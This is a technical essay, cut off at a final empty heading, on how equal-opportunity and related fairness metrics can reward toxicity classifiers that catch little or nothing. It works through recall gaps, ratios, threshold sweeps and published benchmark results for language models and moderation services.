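A classifier that flags nothing catches none of the 200 toxic comments about A or the 100 about B. Its recall is 0% in both groups, so the gap is zero and it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. A classifier that flags everything also passes, with a recall of 100% in both groups, though it wrongly flags all 1,700 harmless comments. Both are constant classifiers, which give every comment the same answer. Some real models come close to this. One of the 56 language models that Kher and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 29.7% on a set of comments that was 29.4% toxic, which is about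 the accuracy that flagging everything would give. Its demographic parity gap was only 1 point.

A program that flags comments at random also satisfies equal opportunity, apart from chance variation. If it flags each comment with a probability of 30%, it will catch, on average, 60 of the toxic comments about A and 30 of those about B, a recall of 30% in both groups. On average, it will also flag 30% of the harmless comments in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity as well, again apart from chance variation.

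Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial predictor of this kind is "always easy to construct", even under equalized odds. Their goal is a good predictor, as measured by a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. They look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the criterion. In the 2016 paper, equal opportunity is therefore a constraint on the search for an accurate classifier. An auditor who reports only the recall gap checks whether a classifier meets that constraint without checking how accurate it is.

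Borkan and colleagues note that for a classifier that produces scores, equal opportunity always holds at thresholds of 0 and 1, where the classifier flags everything or nothing. They also prove that if their average equality gap is zero, equal opportunity holds at some threshold in between. But the theorem allows recall at that threshold to be very low, such as 2%.

One way to tell how far a model is from trivial is to compare it with the most accurate constant classifier, the baseline used in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021). In the running example, the best constant classifier flags nothing and makes 300 mistakes on the 2,000 comments, for an accuracy of 85%. The low-recall model makes 294 mistakes (85.3%), only six fewer, while the high-recall model makes 186 (90.7%).

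The paper describes data on which no classifier can both satisfy equal opportunity and beat the baseline, and gives a condition under which a classifier can do both. The proof starts from the best constant classifier, then changes its predictions on some cases to improve performance and on others to make recall equal again. Equal opportunity therefore usually allows a useful classifier but doesn't require one.

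### Two limits on the gap

Call the recall of the better-served group r(high) and that of the worse-served group r(low). Both lie between 0 and 1, so

gap = r(high) − r(low) ≤ r(high), because r(low) is at least 0, and

gap = r(high) − r(low) ≤ 1 − r(low), because r(high) is at most 1.

The gap can never exceed the better-served group's recall, nor can it exceed the worse-served group's false negative rate.

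If the better-served group has a recall of 5%, the gap is at most 5 points. An audit that allows a 5-point gap would pass every classifier with a recall of 5% or less in both groups, including one that catches 10 of the 200 toxic comments about A and none about B.

The gap is also small when recall is very high, because it cannot exceed the worse-served group's false negative rate. A classifier that misses only 3% of the toxic comments about that group has a gap of at most 3 points. A gap of 1 point could therefore come from recalls of 99% and 98%, or from the low-recall model's 5% and 4%.

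The first limit is easy to misapply by using pooled recall, the share of all toxic comments that the classifier catches. Suppose a classifier catches 15 of 300 toxic comments, a pooled recall of 5%, and all 15 are about group B. If 100 of the 300 toxic comments are about group B, its recall is 15% while group A's is zero, so the gap is 15 points. With the same pooled recall, the gap could be even larger if group B had a smaller share of the toxic comments.

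Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, gives a general formula for this. It concerns the share of people whom a decision maker accepts, but it applies to recall if one counts only toxic comments. Let π be the pooled recall and α the better-served group's share of all toxic comments. The gap is largest when the classifier catches everything in that group before it catches anything in the other:

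largest possible gap = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α)).

With π = 0.05 and α = 1/3, this gives the 15 points above.

Žliobaitė proposes dividing the measured gap by the largest possible one. The low-recall model makes 14 detections. If all of them were about A, the gap would be 7 points, so its actual gap of 1 point is 14% of the maximum. The high-recall model makes 232 detections. If it caught all 200 toxic comments about A and only 32 of those about B, the gap would be 68 points, so its actual gap of 8 points is 12% of the maximum. After this correction, the low-recall model no longer looks better.

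The correction also changed the results in Žliobaitė's own experiments. In a census dataset, 24.7% of people had high incomes, and the share was 19.9 points higher among men than among women. A standard classifier predicted a high income for only 15.4% of people, and its predictions differed by 13.5 points between men and women. The classifier seems more biased than the data after the correction, because its smaller gap was 59.7% of the largest possible at that rate, compared with 54.4% for the data.

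Health researchers face the same problem when they compare rich and poor. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues analyzed surveys from 43 low- and middle-income countries in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (2007). In Bangladesh, skilled staff attended only 8% of births, and the difference between the richest 40% of the population and the poorest 40% was 17 points. In India the difference was 48 points. Bangladesh was not more equal in any useful sense, because 17 points was close to the maximum possible there. If every attended birth had been in the richest 40%, the difference would have been about 20 points.

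### Keeping a tenth of the flags

A simple way to lower recall is to discard detections at random. Suppose a website has time to review only a tenth of the comments that the high-recall model flags. It picks them at random and leaves the rest up. On average, it acts on 16 of the 200 toxic comments about A and 7.2 of the 100 about B. Recall falls from 80% to 8% in A and from 72% to 7.2% in B.

The gap falls from 8 points to 0.8, which is smaller than the low-recall model's gap. The false positive rates fall to 0.8% and 0.6%, so their difference shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, and an equalized odds audit would also show a large improvement. But the site has done nothing to help group B, and it now misses about 277 of the 300 toxic comments instead of 68.

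If k is the share of flags that the site keeps, the new gap is

k × r(A) − k × r(B) = k × [r(A) − r(B)],

so the gap shrinks in proportion to k. The recall ratio, which is the lower group's recall divided by the higher group's, stays the same because k cancels out. Here it is 72/80 = 0.90 before and 7.2/8 = 0.90 after. A toxic comment about B always has 90% of the chance of detection that one about A has.

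The gap can shrink even while B's relative position gets worse. If the site keeps a tenth of the flags on comments about A but only a twentieth of those on comments about B, recall is 8% in A and 3.6% in B. The gap falls from 8 points to 4.4, but the ratio of B's recall to A's also falls, from 0.9 to 0.45. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, similarly argues that when error rates fall in both groups, the absolute difference may shrink even though the proportional difference widens.

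### Raising the threshold

Recall usually falls because someone raises the threshold, which drops the lowest-scoring toxic comments from the detections rather than a random sample. One group may have more of these low-scoring comments than the other.

Suppose the scores of toxic comments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The mean is 1.5 in group A and 1 in group B, so the classifier tends to give toxic comments about B lower scores. At a threshold t, recall is Φ(1.5 − t) in A and Φ(1 − t) in B, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The last column of the table shows the false negative ratio, which is the worse-served group's false negative rate divided by the better-served group's.

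| Threshold | Recall, A | Recall, B | Recall gap (points) | Recall ratio | False negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 | 0.90 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| 1.25 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 | 0.34 | 1.05 |
| 3.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

(Gaps and ratios come from unrounded recalls.)

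As the threshold rises, the gap first doubles and then almost disappears. It is largest at 1.25, halfway between the two means. Below that point, a larger share of B's toxic comments than of A's have scores near the threshold, so each small increase lowers B's recall more than A's. Above it, the larger share is A's, so A's recall falls faster and the gap shrinks.

The ratio of A's recall to B's keeps growing as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0, a toxic comment about A is 1.1 times as likely to be flagged as one about B, and at 3.5 it is 3.7 times as likely. Someone who compared only the recall gaps, 9.2 percentage points at 0 and 1.7 at 3.5, would conclude that the higher threshold was much fairer to B.

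The steady fall in the ratio depends on the shape of the score distributions. A normal distribution thins out quickly at high scores, and the group with the lower mean runs out of high-scoring comments first. If the scores instead followed exponential distributions half a unit apart, the ratio would stay at 0.61 at every high threshold. For any distribution, the gap can't exceed A's recall, so it must approach zero as that recall does.

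Žliobaitė ran a similar sweep on the census data, varying the threshold of a single classifier from 0 to 1. The difference between men and women shrank towards zero at both ends, where the model accepted almost everybody or almost nobody. Žliobaitė points out that the classifier was the same throughout, so it can't have become fairer. The corrected measure was roughly flat over much of the range.

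A threshold sweep that stops early can give the opposite impression. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that as the threshold rose, the difference in false negative rates grew toward 1, while the difference in false positive rates fell to nearly zero. A false negative difference that large means the classifier caught almost every positive case in one group and almost none in another. Raising the threshold further would eventually shrink the difference, but only by lowering recall in the group where it was still high. A high threshold therefore guarantees a small gap only if it makes recall low in every group.

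### One distance, several rankings

James Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about this problem since the 1980s, uses two normal distributions that are also half a standard deviation apart. In *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014), Scanlan imagines four employers who choose from the same applicants but set different cutoffs:

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Difference (points) | Ratio of hiring rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
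|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 9.0% | 11.0 | 2.22 | 1.14 |
| B | 40.0% | 22.6% | 17.4 | 1.77 | 1.29 |
| C | 70.0% | 51.0% | 19.0 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| D | 80.0% | 63.4% | 16.6 | 1.26 | 1.83 |

Employer A looks the most biased by the ratio of hiring rates, D by the ratio of rejection rates, and C by the difference between the rates. Scanlan argues that this is absurd, because the four employers differ only in their cutoffs and the distance between the groups is the same. Scanlan proposes working backwards from each pair of rates to that distance, which gives half a standard deviation for all four.

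This method gives recall distances of 0.26 standard deviations for the high-recall model and 0.11 for the low-recall model. The low-recall model is still fairer by this measure, but by less than the gaps of 8 points and 1 point suggest. The calculation assumes normal distributions, which Scanlan admits is rarely certain.

Another, more basic objection to using it alone is that the distance in the threshold sweep is 0.5 at every threshold, whether the classifier catches most toxic comments or hardly any. Borkan's average equality gap is also constant there, at −0.14 with A as the background. Both measures describe how the classifier scores comments, which is what a developer looking for a flaw in the model wants to know. But the people the comments attack are affected by what the site does at the threshold it uses. Houweling and colleagues consider both differences and ratios meaningful as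 long as the analyst takes the overall level into account.

### Difference or ratio

Equal opportunity can be defined using either the difference between two recalls or their ratio, since equal recalls have a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The choice matters only when the recalls are unequal and an auditor wants to know by how much, which in practice is nearly always.

| Measure | High-recall model | Low-recall model | Model that looks fairer |
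|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gap | 8 points | 1 point | Low-recall |
| Recall ratio | 0.90 | 0.80 | High-recall |
| False negative ratio | 1.40 | 1.01 | Low-recall |

The ratio of two groups' recalls and the ratio of their false negative rates can indicate gaps of different sizes, even though equal recall and equal false negative rates are the same condition. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives a gap of the same size whether one counts catches or misses. Houweling and colleagues found an extreme case of the ratios differing in Brazil, where rich women were 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have skilled help when giving birth, while poor women were over 20 times as likely to go without it.

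When recall is low, a small gap in recall can be a large relative disadvantage. The low-recall model has a gap of one percentage point, yet it catches toxic comments about B at four-fifths of the rate for A.

**The recall ratio**, the worse-served group's recall divided by the better-served group's, corrects for this shrinkage. The gap can't exceed the better-served group's recall, and dividing the gap by that recall gives 1 minus the ratio. The result is 8/80 = 0.10 for the high-recall model and 1/5 = 0.20 for the low-recall model. But the ratio doesn't measure how much the classifier catches. It was 0.90 both when the website acted on all the high-recall model's flags and when it acted on a tenth of them. When recall is high, the ratio can also be near 1 even if one group's miss rate is several times the other's. With recalls of 99% and 95%, the ratio is 0.96, but the classifier misses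 1% of the toxic comments about the better-served group and 5% of those about the worse-served group.

The false negative ratio makes that fivefold difference visible, but it is nearly useless when recall is low. The low-recall model misses 95% of the toxic comments about A. Even if it caught none of those about B, the ratio would be only 100/95, or about 1.05.

Than argues for ratios because absolute differences understate unfairness when risks are low. Error rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, as do error rates of 51% and 50%, but the first pair has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1.02. This is a good argument for using the ratio of false negative rates when a classifier misses few positives. The low-recall model misses almost all of them, so that ratio understates the unfairness, and only a ratio of recalls shows it.

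Ratios of very small numbers are also unstable. Than sets a minimum for the error rate in the denominator and uses it whenever the actual rate is lower, because a large ratio between two negligible error rates has little practical importance. That reasoning doesn't apply to recall, since two recalls near zero mean that the classifier is failing both groups. If both recalls are exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, while the gap is zero.

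*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) divides the unprivileged group's recall by the privileged group's and accepts any ratio from 0.80 to 1.25. The range comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which compares employers' selection rates for different groups. Both toxicity models pass, the low-recall model with exactly 0.80. If it had caught three toxic comments about B instead of four, its ratio would have been 0.60 and it would have failed. If an auditor applied the same range to false negative rates, the high-recall model would fail with 1.40 and the low-recall model would pass with 1.01.

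Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias.

A ratio near parity can also obscure how the underlying rates changed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives a lending example that compares rates of predicted default instead of recall. Adjusting a model of Lending Club loans moved the ratio between income groups from 2.778 to 0.973, almost parity. The adjusted model came this close by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. On another dataset, the ratio ended up within 5% of parity while the difference between the most and least favoured groups tripled.

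Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, object to any purely relative measure of fairness. They compare a model with recalls of 50% and 60% for two groups to one with recalls of 65% and 95%. The second model has higher recall for both groups, but the first has a ratio closer to 1 (0.83 against 0.68) and a smaller gap (10 points against 30).

Their alternative is a weighted average of two quantities, and a higher score means a less fair classifier. The first quantity, which has weight α between 0 and 1, is the false negative rate of the worst-served group. The second compares the two groups' false negative rates. To match their worked example, it must be 1 minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher. They suggest an α of 0.75 where data on disadvantaged groups is unreliable, citing bias in hate speech detection as an example, and 0.25 where no group is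 much worse off than the others.

With α = 0.75, the low-recall model scores 0.72 and the high-recall model 0.28, so the high-recall model is clearly fairer. With α = 0.25, the scores are 0.25 and 0.28, so the low-recall model again looks fairer. The relative part of the score uses false negative rates, which are almost equal when a model misses nearly everything. At the lower α, this near-equality outweighs the 96% false negative rate in group B.

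## Toxicity results where a small gap came with little detection

Real toxicity models have shown the pattern expected from the arithmetic, most clearly among the 56 language models that Kher and colleagues used to test their selection method. The models with the smallest gaps appear to have flagged either almost nothing or almost everything.

### Fifty-six models and 2,000 comments

Kher and colleagues took the models' answers from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark. Each prompt contained a comment from Civil Comments and the question "Is the passage above toxic?", which the model answered "True" or "False". They excluded models with missing answers, which left 56, all from 2023 or earlier. Of the 2,000 comments, 29.4% are toxic; 1,000 mention Black people and 1,000 mention white people.

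The table lists each model's accuracy and its demographic parity gap (the difference in flag rates). Because 70.6% of the comments are harmless, a classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 70.6% and a gap of zero. Four models have exactly those figures: OpenAI's text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001, a small Cohere model from July 2022, and GLM.

The table doesn't include recall, so we can only infer that the four flagged nothing. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag adds one right answer and each wrong flag removes one, so any model with equal numbers of correct and wrong flags also has an accuracy of 70.6%. For example, a model could flag 100 comments about each group, be right on half of them, and end up with the same two figures.

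The gap makes this unlikely. With 1,000 comments per group, one extra flag in either group would produce a gap of 0.1 points, so a gap of 0.0 means that a model flagged exactly as many comments about Black people as about white people. It is far more likely that the four models answered "False" every time than that each matched its flags in both ways by coincidence, but only the individual answers could confirm this.

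OPT-66B is at the other extreme, with an accuracy of 29.5% and a gap of 0.2 points. Flagging every comment would give an accuracy of 29.4%, so OPT-66B probably flagged nearly all of them. Whatever its recall, an accuracy that low means it wrongly flagged at least 822 of the 1,412 harmless comments. Yet only five of the 56 models have a smaller gap. They are the four above and another Cohere model, with an accuracy of 70.5% and a gap of 0.1 points. The accuracy of all six is within 0.1 points of what a classifier would get by giving every comment the same label.

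### How a weight on fairness selects them

A model's score is its accuracy minus a weight times its gap, so a weight of 0.2 means the user would give up 0.2 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE-Instruct-3B | 72.2 | 9.1 | 70.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0 | 23.1 | 67.4 | 48.9 |
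| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 2.0 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| The four models that probably flagged nothing | 70.6 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| OPT-66B | 29.5 | 0.2 | 29.5 | 29.3 |

RedPajama has the highest score if the user cares only about accuracy. Falcon scores higher than RedPajama once the weight on the gap passes about 0.13. Falcon is 0.6 points more accurate than the four models, but its gap is 2 points larger, so they score higher than Falcon once the weight passes 0.6/2.0 = 0.3. Of the 29 weights that Kher and colleagues tried, 11 were above 0.3. A user who considered one more point of gap as bad as one less point of accuracy would choose a model that probably catches no toxic comments.

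A better selection method only finds these models more reliably. When the researchers put all the weight on fairness, the models their method chose over 50,000 rounds had an average gap of 0.55 points, compared with 12.9 points from using the models in turn. The method clearly succeeded by the goal they had set.

The four models rank first at such a low weight partly because the other models perform poorly. Only six of the 56 models are more accurate than flagging nothing, and the most accurate gets 32 more comments right out of 2,000. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a gap of 10 points would rank above the four until the weight reached 1.94.

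Two of the same paper's tests outside toxicity support this reading. In one, the researchers deliberately included a constant predictor among models that estimated people's chance of having a high income, and it became the best choice once the weight on fairness was large enough.

In the other test, on credit default, they adjusted the threshold of one model to narrow its gap from 0.93 points to 0.08. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.9%, the same as predicting that nobody defaults. The adjusted model scored best only at weights above about 15, because a much more accurate competing model already had a gap of 0.26.

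### Demographic parity and recall in these results

The gaps in the table are differences in flag rate, whereas equal opportunity compares recall. If the four models flagged nothing, their flag rates and recalls are all 0%, so the gap is zero by either measure.

The recall gap is unknown for the other models. Falcon's flag rates for the two groups differ by only 2 points, but it could have caught many toxic comments about one group while making a similar number of false alarms about the other. Kher and colleagues argue that a fair classifier should flag comments about both groups equally often. That is right only if comments about both groups are toxic equally often, and their paper gives only the combined toxic share.

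*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) also uses demographic parity to analyze classifiers that label text safe or unsafe. It treats a value closer to 0 as fairer and as a sign that errors depend less on the group. But demographic parity doesn't count errors, so a classifier that called every text safe would get a perfect score.

### A fairness measure that random guessing passes

Nanda, Gowal and Uesato identified the underlying problem in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021). They divided fairness measures into "accuracy-based" ones, which tend to improve as a classifier gets better overall, and "accuracy-agnostic" ones, which don't. They called one measure accuracy-agnostic because a classifier with random scores does perfectly on it. The recall gap is accuracy-agnostic too, since random flagging gives every group the same expected recall.

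The researchers wanted to know how best to train a toxicity classifier with a few good labels and many poor ones. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments from Civil Comments and replaced those for another 878,620 with the predictions of neural networks trained to imitate the raters. They then trained several classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model. One learned only from the human labels, while others learned from both sets, some with a final round of training on the human labels alone.

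To measure fairness, they averaged three of Borkan's measures over 13 identity groups. Two were accuracy-based, the subgroup AUC and the BPSN AUC. The accuracy-agnostic one was the negative average equality gap, which deals with harmless comments:

P(a random harmless subgroup comment outscores a random harmless background comment) − ½.

The classifiers that had a final round of training on human labels reached overall AUCs of 94.86% to 94.94%, compared with about 94.2% for the classifier trained only on human labels. The final round also gave the best results on both accuracy-based fairness measures, but those measures ranked the training methods in the same order as overall AUC did. Nanda and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the final round had reduced bias or only made the classifiers more accurate.

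The accuracy-agnostic measure suggested that greater accuracy was the explanation. With every training method, harmless comments about an identity group outscored harmless background comments between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, and the classifier trained only on human labels did slightly better than the others. Repeating the experiment with better synthetic labels produced similar rankings but smaller differences between methods.

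An unbiased classifier would score 50% on that comparison, and so would random guessing. By this measure alone, a random classifier is fairer than every model in the study, even though all of their AUCs were above 94%. The measure was still useful there because the models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy could explain little of any difference between them. Kher's 56 models range in accuracy from 29.5% to 72.2%, so comparing them by gap alone is much riskier.

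In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) reduced this risk by plotting fairness against balanced accuracy for more than a dozen language models trained to detect toxic text. They chose balanced accuracy because one of their datasets contained so few toxic comments that plain accuracy could mislead. A classifier that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare toxic comments are. If the four models in Kher's table flagged nothing, they would score 50% on this measure instead of 70.6%, which would make their failure obvious. Baldini and colleagues also found that optimizing for accuracy alone could produce models that differed widely in fairness, so the gap needs to be measured even when accuracy is high.

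### Commercial moderation services

Commercial services can also miss most of the abuse in a test. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five moderation services during 2024. They used several datasets, including Civil Comments and ToxiGen, and balanced each so that half the examples were toxic. ToxiGen contains largely machine-generated statements that often express hate without slurs or open insults.

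| Service | Civil Comments: toxic missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: toxic missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

(The table omits OpenAI's service because its published error rates on ToxiGen don't match its published accuracy.)

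Perspective caught 79.1% of the toxic examples in Civil Comments but only 24.6% of those in ToxiGen. Its AUC on ToxiGen was still 82.9%, so it usually gave toxic statements higher scores than harmless ones, but the threshold was too high for this kind of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues likewise suggest that threshold settings may explain some of the services' errors, since AUC tended to be higher than accuracy. The same recall gap between groups could therefore mean different things on the two datasets, even for one service.

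The researchers also examined eight targeted groups, but their table of results by group contains AUCs instead of recalls. Each is a "pinned" AUC, calculated on examples about the group mixed with random examples from the whole dataset. For Perspective on ToxiGen, it ranged from 72% for Latino people to 90% for women. Pinned AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many hateful statements about either group the service missed.

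Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen examples about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless examples. The other 200 were harmless, so it also caught at least 185 toxic ones, a recall of at least 92.5%. Its pinned AUC for the group was 49%, about what random scores would give. But its overall recall on the dataset was 64.5%, so an auditor who compared only recall would conclude that it protected Jewish people especially well.

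### Language models in 2026

Some recent models still behave almost like constant classifiers. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested a range of models on four hate-speech datasets. One small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, labelled almost all of 3,203 social media comments as hateful, although only 782 were. Its recall was 99.9%, so it missed about one hateful comment. The recall gap between any two groups would therefore be close to zero, unless one of them had very few hateful comments.

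Qwen3.5-2B had a macro-F1 of 0.220, lower than the 0.431 it would have scored by labelling every comment non-hateful. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful comments, each of which combines precision and recall.

Another model, Decider, which is small and built to choose among fixed answers, lost most of its recall when the researchers changed the question. It caught 76% of the hateful statements in HateCheck when asked directly whether each was hateful. The researchers then split the definition into two questions, whether a statement targeted a protected group and whether it abused that same target, and counted the statement as hateful only if Decider answered yes to both. Recall fell to 17%. HateCheck records which group most of its statements refer to, so the researchers could have calculated recall by group, but their main results don't include it.

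The commercial models in the study were far from either extreme. On HateXplain, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol caught 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94%, but only 49% of its flags were correct.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found a similar trade-off in tweets in several languages. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall for Perspective or the open classifiers tested, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. A website operator who wants few false alarms therefore has good reason to accept low recall, which may come with a small recall gap.

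### Poor detection with a large gap

An inaccurate model can still treat groups very differently if it doesn't give nearly every comment the same label. In Kher's table, nine models have demographic parity gaps above 25 points, and all nine are less accurate than flagging nothing would be. RedPajama-INCITE-Base-3B has the largest gap, at 76.1 points, so it must have flagged at least 76.1% of the comments about one group and at most 23.9% of those about the other. These are again gaps in flag rates, and the models' recall is unknown.

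The commercial services sometimes had low recall. Microsoft's service missed nearly two-thirds of the toxic examples in ToxiGen, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people. Most services also often missed hate against disabled people. The paper does not give miss rates for each group, so the size of the recall gaps is unclear.

Human moderation can have the same two faults. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated how far existing numbers of moderators could reduce people's exposure to hateful tweets. There were too few moderators to reduce it substantially overall, but English, French and German users got meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese content remained "effectively unmoderated". The simulation measured exposure, not recall, but it illustrates how a large gap can persist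 under low total detection when most of the limited effort goes to a few groups.

### What papers report alongside the gap

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) measured the equal opportunity gap on Civil Comments. They had Llama-3.2-3B produce 32 separate lines of reasoning about each comment, each ending in a verdict. A second model scored the reasoning for bias, and verdicts backed by fairer reasoning counted for more in the final vote. They compared comments about Christians with comments about Muslims, and ran a separate comparison for sexual orientation.

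The weighted vote reduced disparities by up to 40% and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The main results include accuracy, the equal opportunity gap and the equalized odds gap but not each group's recall, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap narrowed because the model caught more toxic comments about the group with lower recall or fewer about the other.

The higher accuracy could still have come with lower recall. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and catches 80 of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging 300 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 68%. If it flags fewer comments, catching 40 toxic ones and wrongly flagging 100 harmless ones, its accuracy rises to 84% even though its recall halves. Hall and colleagues give no sign that this happened in their experiment, but their main figures cannot rule it out. Like the Alan Turing Institute, they describe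 a gap of zero as "perfect fairness".

Some papers report enough for readers to tell that the gaps came from classifiers that caught most of the toxic or hateful text. Halevy and colleagues gave the miss rate for each dialect, and Wang and Song reported balanced accuracy alongside their differences in missed hate.

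## Choosing or training a model under an equal opportunity constraint

Developers can use equal opportunity to build a classifier as well as to audit one. They usually require equal recall in every group and then look for the best classifier that meets the requirement. How much toxic content that classifier catches depends on how they define "best", and a classifier chosen for accuracy may catch none.

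### One threshold per group

Hardt and colleagues start from a model that someone has already trained and that gives each case a score. They leave the model as it is and change only the thresholds:

1. Draw a ROC curve for each group. The curve plots the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and recall (vertical axis) at every possible threshold, from flagging nothing in the bottom left corner to flagging everything in the top right.
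2. Pick a target recall and draw a horizontal line at that height.
3. Find where the line crosses each group's curve, and use the threshold at that point for that group. Recall is now equal, though the false positive rates may differ.
4. Work out the expected loss, which is the average cost of the classifier's mistakes. Repeat for other targets and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The search in the last step is quick because the loss is a convex function of the target recall, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

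Equal opportunity requires equal recall across groups but doesn't specify what that recall should be. In the two bell curves from the threshold sweep, toxic comments about A have a mean score of 1.5 and those about B a mean score of 1. Thresholds of 1 for A and 0.5 for B give both groups a recall of 69.1%, while thresholds of 3 and 2.5 give both a recall of 6.7%. Both pairs satisfy the criterion exactly, so the choice between them has to be based on the loss function.

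The same technique can equalize other rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Under any shared threshold, the first group has a higher false positive rate and the second has a higher false negative rate. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's.

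Surana tried to match total error rates using separate thresholds, but this helped little because many of the errors were harmless comments with very high scores. Recall is easier to match because lowering a group's threshold raises its recall or leaves it unchanged, though it also produces more false positives.

A developer also has to choose the thresholds on data that the model hasn't trained on. A model that has memorized its training data makes no mistakes there, so every group's recall is 100% and the gap between groups is zero. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a decision tree that predicts income. A Fairlearn method that enforces equal opportunity on the training data produced a gap of zero there and 8.8 points on new data. Setting the thresholds on separate data cut the gap on new data to 1.1 points, and accuracy stayed at 81%. If a case's group hasn't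 been recorded, the OxonFair toolkit can guess it with a second classifier.

### How maximizing accuracy can lead to zero recall

Suppose a new set of 2,000 comments contains 1,000 that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B. The classifier can divide each group's comments into a suspicious batch and the rest, but it cannot distinguish between comments within a batch.

| Batch | Comments | Chance of being toxic | Expected toxic | Expected harmless |
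|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, suspicious | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| A, the rest | 900 | 2% | 18 | 882 |
| B, suspicious | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| B, the rest | 900 | 2% | 18 | 882 |

There are 58 toxic comments about A and 78 about B, so a classifier that flags nothing makes 136 errors. Flagging a batch reduces errors only if more than half of it is toxic, which is true only of B's suspicious batch. The most accurate classifier flags those 100 comments and makes 116 errors, with a recall of 0% for A and 77% for B.

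Now require the same recall, t, in both groups. To catch 58t toxic comments about A, the classifier must flag some of A's suspicious batch at random, and it will wrongly flag 1.5 harmless comments for each toxic one, or 87t in all. To catch 78t toxic comments about B, it will wrongly flag 52t. The number of errors is therefore

136 − 58t − 78t + 87t + 52t = 136 + 3t.

The formula holds until the classifier has flagged all of A's suspicious batch, at a recall of 40/58, or 69%. Beyond that, it has to flag comments about A from the 2% batch, which adds 49 false positives for every toxic comment caught, so errors rise much faster. Errors are lowest at t = 0, so the most accurate classifier with equal recall flags nothing.

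A classifier that catches nothing makes 136 errors, for an accuracy of 93.2%. At a recall of 69%, the classifier would catch 94 of the 136 toxic comments and make only two more errors, for an accuracy of 93.1%.

Allowing a small gap in recall doesn't help much. If the developer accepts a gap of up to 5 points, the most accurate classifier allowed has a recall of 0% for A and 5% for B, and makes about 135 errors. It closely resembles the low-recall model in the running example.

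The result changes if a missed toxic comment costs more than a false flag. If it costs c times as much, the total cost is

136c + (139 − 136c)t.

Once c passes 139/136, or about 1.02, the cost falls as recall rises, and the best equal recall jumps from zero to 69%.

| Cost of a miss, measured in false flags | Best equal recall |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.02 | 0% |
| 1.02 to 21.3 | 69% |
| 21.3 to 49 | 77% |
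| More than 49 | 100% |

A developer who considers a miss even 5% worse than a false flag should therefore choose a very different classifier than a developer who maximizes accuracy. The exact figures come from the invented batches, but abrupt jumps like this can occur whenever a model sorts comments into only a few levels of suspicion.

### Data on which no fair classifier beats a constant one

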